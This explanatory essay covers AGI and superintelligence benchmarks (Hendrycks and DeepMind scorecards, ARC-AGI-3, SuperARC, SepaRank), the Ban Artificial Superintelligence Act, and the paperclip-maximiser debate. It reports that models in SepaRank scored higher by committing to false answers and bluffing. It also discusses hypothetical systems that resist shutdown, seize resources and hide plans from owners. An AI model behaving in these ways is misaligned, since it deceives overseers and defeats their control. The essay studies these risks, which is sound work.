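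AI may have succeeded on some problems partly because people neglected them. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems, because people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people made little progress on the Erdős conjecture because they believed it and so didn't try to disprove it. But neglect can't explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than a century and a half.

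On the other reading, the proofs show creativity only where answers can be checked. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and discard whatever Lean rejects, so Lean does much of the checking that a human author has to do alone. Stories have no such checker. Research ideas can be tested, but testing is slow and expensive, and the AI's lead over human experts disappeared when researchers did it. People also chose most of the famous problems, so the models didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking.

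A checker can't supply ideas, though. If each step of a 100-step proof offered ten plausible moves, there would be 10^100 possible routes, far too many for any computer to try. To find a proof, a model must be good at picking out promising routes long before Lean can confirm that one of them works. Human mathematicians also had Lean but hadn't found these proofs.

So the first reading seems right about the proofs. They show that AI systems can now produce new and valuable work at the highest level in at least one field. They don't show whether this ability extends to work without a checker, and the evidence on that is old. The stories came from models of 2023 and 2025 and the research ideas from a 2024 system, whereas the proofs came from some of the strongest models of late 2026. The results could therefore differ because of the kind of work or because of the age of the models. To find out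 which, researchers could repeat the execution study with one of the models that produced the proofs.

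## Two scorecards for AGI

The proofs of 2026 show what AI can do in one field, but an AGI would have to match people across most cognitive tasks. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how close AI systems are to doing that by dividing general intelligence into ten parts and testing each one. The groups chose different parts, and neither treated common sense or creativity as a separate part.

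### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived this theory from a century of test results using factor analysis, the method that Beaty and colleagues used on creativity scores. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as storing memories, and those into narrow ones, such as remembering the gist of a story. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and only a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

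| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks for storing memories test whether a model can recall things it learned in an earlier session, such as a phone number or the plot of a story. Neither model scored a point on them.

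Because the scheme is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test, anyone can use it to grade a model, but two graders may disagree. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two totals, neither of them for a current model.

### What common sense and ideas are worth

Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge and counts for 2 points out of 100. Sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking a loaf. To earn the points, a model must score above 85% on Physical IQA and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement, and there is no partial credit.

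That is a low bar, since even the small model Gemma 3 12B passed the Physical IQA mark in Chizhov and colleagues' tests. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such datasets as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise graders to reword questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. They still gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense. One co-author, Gary Marcus, had argued alongside Davis about a year earlier that AI still lacked common sense. GPT-5 later gave inconsistent answers to the car wash question.

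Creativity doesn't appear on the list. The closest item is "ideational fluency", which counts for 1 point under memory retrieval. A sample task is to list as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, a timed version of the Alternative Uses Task. A model earns the point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. Chatbots were already beating the average person on similar tasks in 2023.

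A system with no common sense and no fluency of ideas, but full marks on everything else, would therefore score 100 − 2 − 1 = 97. If GPT-5 lost both abilities, its score would drop from 57 to 54, assuming it had earned the point for ideas.

In practice the loss would be larger, because other items also need these capacities. The system might lose 1 point on Winograd schemas (which count as reading), 2 on working out what people believe, 2 on spotting physically impossible events in videos, and 2 on rephrasing ideas and finding alternative solutions to practical problems. Even then it would score 90, so it would look close to AGI although it wouldn't qualify.

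Some of the weights are also odd. Having ideas, moving a mouse pointer quickly and listing words that rhyme with "tone" each earn 1 point. The scheme has no points for a good short story. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't raise GPT-5's score, since it already had all 10 points for mathematics. That follows from the definition, because well-educated adults can't prove the hypothesis, but it means the scheme leaves out the best evidence of creativity in AI so far.

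### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind, which had earlier proposed levels of AGI, published its own list of faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habits). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

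Their protocol has three steps:

1. Give the system many different tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that they can't leak into training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

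The result is a profile of ten percentages with no total. A system that outperformed 95% of people on nine faculties and 20% on the tenth would have a serious weakness, however good its average. The profile compares systems with people more carefully than a fixed pass mark such as 85% does, but it takes far more work. The paper contains only invented profiles and no results for real systems.

Common sense is listed under memory, as knowledge of causes, time, space and basic physics, and again under problem solving, as the ability to use such knowledge in real situations. This separation is useful because many models that failed questions like the car wash one could use the missing fact once someone stated it. Unlike the single item in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, tests built on this list could show that a model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it.

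Burnell and colleagues discuss creativity but leave it off the list. They argue that judgements of quality are subjective and depend on the field, and that producing things that are new and good may be a feature of intelligent behaviour in general. The second doubt also applies to the single creative factor in AGC-Bench. Burnell and colleagues suggest testing the ingredients of creativity instead, including world knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility. They say cognitive flexibility includes producing a wide variety of ideas, but their detailed entry for it mentions only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. Someone who wrote tests from that entry could easily leave out the variety of ideas.

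DeepMind held a public contest for new tests because it considers existing ones inadequate for several faculties. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes, a deadline of 16 April and results on 1 June. The contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one of the entries, a benchmark for executive functions. Neither memory nor problem solving had a category, so the contest was unlikely to produce better tests of common sense. Any new test would need results from a representative sample of adults before it could place a system on DeepMind's scale.

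### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists grouped human abilities by how people's test scores vary together. People who are good at unfamiliar puzzles, for example, tend to do well on other cognitive tests too. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI systems. They gave the ten abilities equal weight because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine.

A model's score depends on what the designers choose to count, such as speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 54 out of 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, or 60% instead of 57%.

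*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Psychologists developed the underlying theory without any verdict on AI in mind, so the scorecard's designers couldn't tailor the theory to the answer they wanted. But they chose how to adapt the tests, how much each ability counts and how to combine the results.

Both groups reply that people are the natural reference point, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know. Burnell and colleagues also say they measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and expect to revise their list as AI develops abilities that people lack.

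This is a good reply if the question is whether a machine matches people, which is how both groups understand AGI. It doesn't show that the scores predict how a machine will behave at work (their criterion validity). Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test this for all ten faculties.

### What a total can hide

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. Suppose one system scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories, while another scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Both earn 9 points from these scores, although the first can't retain anything new and the second is only slow.

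Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Another remedy would be to multiply the scores instead of adding them, as Kim and Runco proposed for creativity. But neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 can store memories, so a geometric mean of the ten ability scores would give both models a total of 0 and hide the progress between them.

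Using a geometric mean wouldn't help with common sense either. The otherwise perfect system with no common sense and no fluency of ideas would have 8 out of 10 for general knowledge, 9 out of 10 for memory retrieval and full marks for everything else. Its geometric mean would be (0.8 × 0.9)^(1/10), or 96.8%, almost the same as the 97% from adding. The choice of formula makes little difference because common sense is only a small part of one ability.

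DeepMind's profile has no total score, but the score for a single faculty could hide the same weakness. Memory covers common sense as well as knowledge of law, medicine, finance and programming, and the paper leaves open how to combine the tasks. A system with an encyclopaedic knowledge of law could get a high memory score despite knowing little about everyday life.

### Learning speed as the target

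The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. Both scorecards include some learning, but Chollet makes it the main measure. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that the solver hasn't seen before.

In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

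Entrants can't use the strongest commercial models, because their systems must run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It used a compressed open-source model. The model's agents wrote and tested small programs to transform the grids, and another agent checked and revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

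ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers first tried the games on about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves people need. People can solve all the games, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

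By September the test was nearly saturated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 in July. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% in the second set-up, according to Faisal.

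The set-up affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the more generous set-up, well above its best result in the standard one. This complicates comparisons with people, who need no special software to remember what they have just tried. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the extra software a workaround for a weak memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.

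In the more generous set-up, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. So at least in these games, an AI system can now learn as efficiently as people by Chollet's standard. (The run cost about $17,000, so this is efficiency in moves, not money.)

Even so, ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. When the test came out, Chollet argued that a true AGI would eventually solve it because ordinary people can, as The Decoder reported. If he is right, failing the test is evidence that a system is not an AGI, but a system could pass without being one.

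ARC-AGI-3 also largely leaves out common sense and creativity. Its designers restricted the games to very basic knowledge so that nobody could win by knowing more about the world. A model could score 100% without knowing what a car wash is. Since each game sets its own goal, an original idea helps only if it saves moves. ARC Prize is now considering how to test "open-ended innovation", which would come closer to testing creativity.

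### Is generality the wrong goal?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the goal of general intelligence. They argue that people are not general either, because we are good at what our ancestors needed to survive and overlook what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a modern program. They also argue that a specialist tends to beat a generalist with the same resources, so one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry.

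In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They think no checklist of fixed skills can ever be complete.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

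They are probably right about people, but this barely weakens the two scorecards, which are meant only to compare AI with people. The case for specialists also looks weaker after the proofs of 2026, several of which came from versions of Claude, a general-purpose model. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply with their argument that seemingly general models often work by sending different tasks to different specialised parts.

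A bigger problem is that they don't define which tasks are useful. Measuring how fast a system learns useful tasks requires choosing some first, and that choice brings back a checklist of sorts.

Common sense would not be a separate item on this scorecard. Goldfeder and colleagues think that learning quickly requires strong assumptions about how the world works, and such assumptions are much of what common sense provides. They would therefore see its effects only indirectly, for example in how soon a laundry robot learns not to put a wool jumper in a hot wash.

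## How superintelligence could be recognised

Neither scorecard for AGI can measure much beyond the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues' total stops at 100, and a DeepMind profile goes no higher once a system outperforms everyone in the sample. A system slightly better than the best people could get the same marks as one vastly better. That difference matters for Bostrom's definition, which requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed people.

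Examiners struggle to write a more difficult exam for a candidate who knows more than they do. A question distinguishes between candidates only if some get it right and others get it wrong, so examiners need a good idea of what the candidates will find hard.

People can check some answers that they could never have found themselves. In the caterer's version of 3-SAT, trying every menu could take billions of years, but anyone can check a proposed menu by reading down the guest list. A plan for reforming a country's schools is harder to mark, because good judges would disagree about it and the results would take decades to appear. An exam that people could mark reliably would therefore leave out many of the domains in Bostrom's definition.

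Researchers and lawmakers have tried to get round this by comparing AI with ever larger groups of people, using mathematics instead of comparisons with people, having AI systems examine each other, and writing a definition into law.

### Outperforming everyone, or a whole profession

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, defines five levels of performance. A system at the second level is about as good as a typical skilled adult, and one at the top level outperforms everybody. Narrow systems are rated separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated superhuman in its field but is not a superintelligence.

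Testing a sample of people can't establish that a system beats everybody. If the system outperforms all 1,000 people in a random sample, as many as 0.3% of people, or about 24 million worldwide, could still be better. Testers could recruit champions instead, but most abilities don't have a world championship. A system only slightly better than the best person at each task would also reach the top level without greatly exceeding people.

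*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. To count as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As a minimum, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem. The AI must reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. Millions of AI copies working together count as one system.

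Nobody is likely to run this experiment. Employing 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion, and the result would cover only one task. For a few famous problems, the historical record is a rough substitute. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, though never as one coordinated team, before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Most tasks have no such record, so testers would have to guess what the experts could have achieved.

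Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it does almost as well alone as with help from a large group of people. That would be easier to test, since researchers could run the system with and without helpers. They rejected it partly because it could be much harder to meet, as people who use AI become more capable too. They also thought it could mislead readers into thinking that people would no longer matter, when people would still need to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

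In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) objects that existing accounts of the stages from narrow AI to superintelligence describe the stages without measuring them. He instead scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of ten qualities, including planning, autonomy and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. But one of his suggested reference points for a score of 1 is the performance of an expert team, and any higher result is capped at 1. With that reference point, a system slightly better than the experts would get the same score as one that was far better.

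### A formula that leaves people out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't refer to people at all. They called it universal intelligence. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could simulate, with simple tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
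- μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated kitchen, with rules for how it changes and what it rewards. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer program could produce.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
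- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there were only two environments, noughts and crosses with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with 6 (real programs would be far longer). Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.8 at noughts and crosses and 0.2 at chess scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.103. Another agent that earns 0.6 at noughts and crosses and a perfect 1 at chess scores 0.6/8 + 1/64, or about 0.091, so it is rated less intelligent even though it is much better at chess.

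The weights keep the total finite even though there are infinitely many environments. However, everyday settings that require common sense would have almost no influence on the score, because a realistic kitchen, for example, would presumably take a very long program to describe. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length, so changing the language could change how agents rank.

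Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that produces an environment, which is impossible to compute in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, a tester has to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Hutter has also described an ideal agent, AIXI, which would get the highest possible score, but it is incomputable too. Genewein and colleagues write that real systems can only approximate it from below.

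Genewein and colleagues use the formula to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends well beyond people, so superintelligence doesn't need an exact threshold. They don't use it as a test. They also mention restricting the sum to tasks that people care about now or might in future. That would probably give kitchen tasks more weight, but someone would have to choose which tasks to include.

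### SuperARC and the shortest explanation

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues), which Hector Zenil's team published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, turns part of this theory into a practical test. It treats intelligence as the ability to compress data by finding a short rule behind it.

A program can reproduce the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 by printing the six numbers, but that program gets longer with every number added. A program that squares each whole number in turn stays about the same length however far the sequence goes, and it predicts that the next number is 49. The shorter explanation predicts better because it captures the rule.

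In some SuperARC tasks of this kind, a model predicts how a sequence continues. In others, it writes a formula or a program that generates the sequence, and the researchers check whether the answer is correct and how far it can be compressed. Since they can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, they estimate it by running a huge number of very small programs and recording how often each output appears. Simple outputs appear often because many short programs produce them.

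In one experiment, models had to predict the final digit of sequences of zeros and ones that followed a hidden rule. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of three models built to forecast data over time, Lag-Llama got 70% right, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%. On random sequences, which even a superintelligence could not predict better than chance, all three did about as well as guessing.

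The language models' formulas became longer and less structured as the sequences became more complex, and eventually the models just repeated the sequence. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an early version of the study, reported that newer model versions sometimes did worse than older ones and that leading models were "still far from AGI or ASI".

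Part of this pattern would appear even in a perfect system. By definition, the shortest program that produces a sequence gets longer as the sequence gets more complex, and for a random sequence, no program is much shorter than one that prints it in full. Printing counts as a failure only when a shorter rule exists. The models are also old, with one of the better performers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dating from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

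SuperARC also has a construct validity problem. The researchers' own method, which combines their complexity estimates with pattern matching, predicted sequences better than the specialised forecasting models, but nobody would call it a superintelligence. Similarly, a short word-picking program beat people and language models at the Divergent Association Task. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't capture all of human cognition, and they don't necessarily expect people to do well on it. Zenil also has a commercial interest in which approach to AI looks promising, because he founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare.

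### Models that examine each other

In 2026 researchers proposed "adversarial psychometrics", in which AI systems write the exam themselves. Nobody has to know the right answers, because a system earns points for asking questions that distinguish between the other systems.

Their version, called SepaRank, works like this:

1. One model, the proposer, asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which the others can't see.
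2. Several other models, the solvers, each state how likely they think it is that the committed answer is "yes".
3. The proposer earns more points the more widely those probabilities vary.
4. Each solver loses points equal to the square of the distance between its probability and the committed answer, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0.
5. The models take turns as proposer, and their final scores combine both roles.

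One question from the trials asked whether Windsor in Canada is farther south than Detroit, which it is. Suppose the proposer commits to "yes", three solvers give that answer a 90% probability and two give it 10%. The first three solvers lose 0.01 points each and the other two lose 0.81 each. The proposer does well because the solvers' answers are far apart. It would have earned nothing if all five had said 90%.

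The scoring also discourages questions that nobody could answer. If a proposer asks whether a number it has secretly picked is even, a sensible solver gives a probability of 50% and loses 0.25 whatever the answer is. If all the solvers do this, the proposer gets nothing for it.

The researchers ran ten games with 11 models from five companies. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places, and the much older GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-4o mini was often confident and wrong, losing an average of 0.388 points per question, so it would have done better by always saying 50%. The models' scores correlated at 0.94 with their average results on ordinary benchmarks and at 0.95 with their WinoGrande results. But a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only 11 models of very different strength. The correlation also supports the method only in the range where human-written tests still work, and the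 method is meant to go beyond that range.

A proposer can game SepaRank by lying. In one version of the contest, proposers wrote short computer programs and committed to an output for each. They committed to the real output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times as many points, and the winner, GPT-5.5, was the least honest proposer. The researchers suspect that false commitments scored higher because some solvers worked through the code while others anticipated a trick, which spread their answers apart.

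Solvers adapted to this. In a separate trial, one model asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no" as the answer. Another solver then treated that model's questions as coin tosses. The contest therefore partly measures skill at bluffing and at reading opponents. The researchers regard understanding other agents as part of intelligence, which is reasonable, but someone with these skills isn't necessarily good at science. Organisers could run the programs and penalise false commitments. For questions in ordinary language, they would need a judge who knew the answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

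Even an honest contest only ranks the players, so the winner might be a superintelligence or merely the best of a weak group. Adding people would help place the scores on a human scale, but only until the AI systems beat all the human players easily.

### A definition in law

A law against superintelligence needs a definition that officials can apply before anyone has built one. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count if it met either of two conditions:

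- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

"Most" is a much lower bar than "virtually all". A system that beat people at 60 of 100 tasks and failed the other 40 could be a superintelligence under the bill, but not under Bostrom's definition or DeepMind's. The result would also depend on who chose the tasks, and on whether "human" performance means a typical adult's or a leading expert's.

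In a summary published before the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar considered an even lower bar. They included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI as well. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced refers to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

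The second condition doesn't require general intelligence. A system with exceptional skill in biology and hacking might meet it despite being mediocre at everything else. No one can safely test the condition directly, so regulators would have to infer the danger from simulations or tests of separate skills.

The bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

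Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason grants that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill doesn't qualify the word "automate".

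If the sponsors described current models accurately, the objection is correct. The sponsors may not see this as a flaw, because a ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed could come too late. But the list of precursors then covers AI that might be a step towards superintelligence, which is a much larger group. The wording matters to developers because they could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

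A separate part of the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had set rules. According to Stan, the sponsors' summary sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 operations used in training. Developers can count operations without testing the system, but the count is only a rough guide to ability and goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^25 operations today with about a ninth as many in two years, which would put the new model below the threshold.

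Cappelletti gives the bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### A system that proves theorems but fails everyday questions

Suppose an AI system called Prover settles famous mathematical problems that had defeated generations of experts, but tells people to walk to the car wash and gets most other everyday questions wrong too. Prover exaggerates a real unevenness, since the strongest models of 2026 are good at both. The standards disagree about it:

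| Standard | Is Prover a superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Top level of *Levels of AGI* | No, it is superhuman only in a narrow field |
| *From AGI to ASI* | No, though it may beat large groups of experts at mathematics |
| Universal intelligence | No verdict, because the score has no threshold and nobody can compute it |
| SuperARC | No clear verdict, but it could score very well |
| SepaRank | No verdict, only a rank among the systems that took part |
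| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably not, unless it beats people at most other tasks or could disempower humanity |

SuperARC would miss Prover's weakness, since finding the rule behind a sequence of numbers requires no knowledge of cars. In SepaRank, a rival could discover the weakness and exploit it. If the other solvers knew that the car has to be at the car wash and Prover didn't, the question would divide the solvers' answers and earn the rival points every time. But this works only if the other solvers get the question right. In February 2026, when 42 of 53 models recommended walking, a contest among those 42 could have produced near-unanimous wrong answers, and the proposer would have had little reason to ask the question again.

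Under the bill, Prover's everyday mistakes might not matter. If its mathematical ability allowed it to automate AI research, it would have a precursor trait, which would make it illegal without a court having to decide whether it was a superintelligence.

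## Would common sense make a powerful system safe?

Suppose the developers of Prover, the imaginary system that proves theorems but fails everyday questions, gave it as much common sense as mathematical ability. It would no longer tell people who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Whether it would also be safe is an older dispute, much of it about a thought experiment involving paperclips.

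### The paperclip maximiser

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It has nothing against people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them. The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Developers give a system a goal that covers only part of what they want, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
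2. The system is extremely good at finding plans that achieve its goal.
3. The best plans involve seizing resources and preventing anyone from switching the system off, because a system that is off makes no paperclips.
4. Becoming more capable doesn't make the system drop the goal.
5. It therefore carries out a plan that is disastrous for everyone, including whoever wanted the paperclips.

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not limit what a system does to make them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a system that must make exactly one million. Suppose it gets 1 point for succeeding and 0 otherwise. When it has finished, it might be 99.99% sure of its count, so its expected score is 0.9999. Building more counting machines could raise that to 0.99999. Nothing else would raise its score, so the system keeps building them even though the gain is tiny.

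Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A system whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. He classifies the paperclip example separately because its harm comes from the resources the system uses up. The worry is old. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house.

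Adding detail to a wish may not make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary "Outcome Pump", a machine that resets time until a chosen outcome happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and the machine can't process English, so you specify a large distance between her and the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be uninjured, but each new version of the wish still leaves out something any human rescuer would take for granted.

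Step 4 rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a programmer could make a chess program play to lose by reversing how it scores positions, and it would search for bad moves as skilfully as it had for good ones. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible and doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, so the argument also needs step 1, in which developers fail to give the system the goal they had in mind.

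### "It would know better"

The story seems contradictory to many critics. They argue that a system able to outwit all of humanity would have to understand people very well, so it would surely know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the Earth turned into them.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argued that interpreting what a speaker means in context and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, not extras that an engineer might forget to install. He also thought it absurd that people would give such a system control of the world without testing it.

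The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related argument in a 2019 article for *The New York Times*. She discussed an imagined climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level by getting rid of people. She doubted that a system could be superintelligent without basic common sense, or that anyone could separate intelligence from the emotions and culture that shape human goals. If she is right, the orthogonality thesis describes minds that nobody could build.

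Richard Loosemore gave the most detailed version of this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The AI has plenty of evidence that people don't mean this by happiness, including their loud objections. It must also know that its own reasoning can go wrong, as any system that learns from experience has to. Loosemore argues that a sensible system would treat the conflict between its plan and the evidence as a sign of error. A system that ignored the conflict would presumably ignore evidence elsewhere too, blunder constantly, and never become capable enough to threaten anybody.

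### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Bostrom argues that the AI may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant. But its goal is the one they programmed into it, which may differ from what they meant, so their intentions matter to it only when knowing them helps it reach that goal.

Suppose a system values only the number of paperclips and is choosing between two plans. In one, it runs a factory as its owner expects and makes a million paperclips. In the other, it seizes the world's steel and makes a trillion. It correctly predicts that the second plan would horrify its owner, but chooses it anyway because it makes more paperclips. Better common sense would make that prediction more accurate and help the system hide the plan until the owner could no longer interfere.

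Rob Bensinger had already replied to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He agreed that a superintelligence could work out what people value, but argued that developers have to give the system its goals early on, when both they and the system understand human values poorly. By the time the system understands those values well, it is already acting on the goals it has, and it has no reason to replace them with the ones its developers wish they had chosen.

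Neither side expects a superintelligence to misunderstand a plain request. Pinker and Loosemore argue that a very intelligent system could not understand a request and still act against its obvious meaning, and Mitchell argues that intelligence and goals cannot vary independently. Bostrom and Bensinger argue that understanding a request is not enough to make a system follow it.

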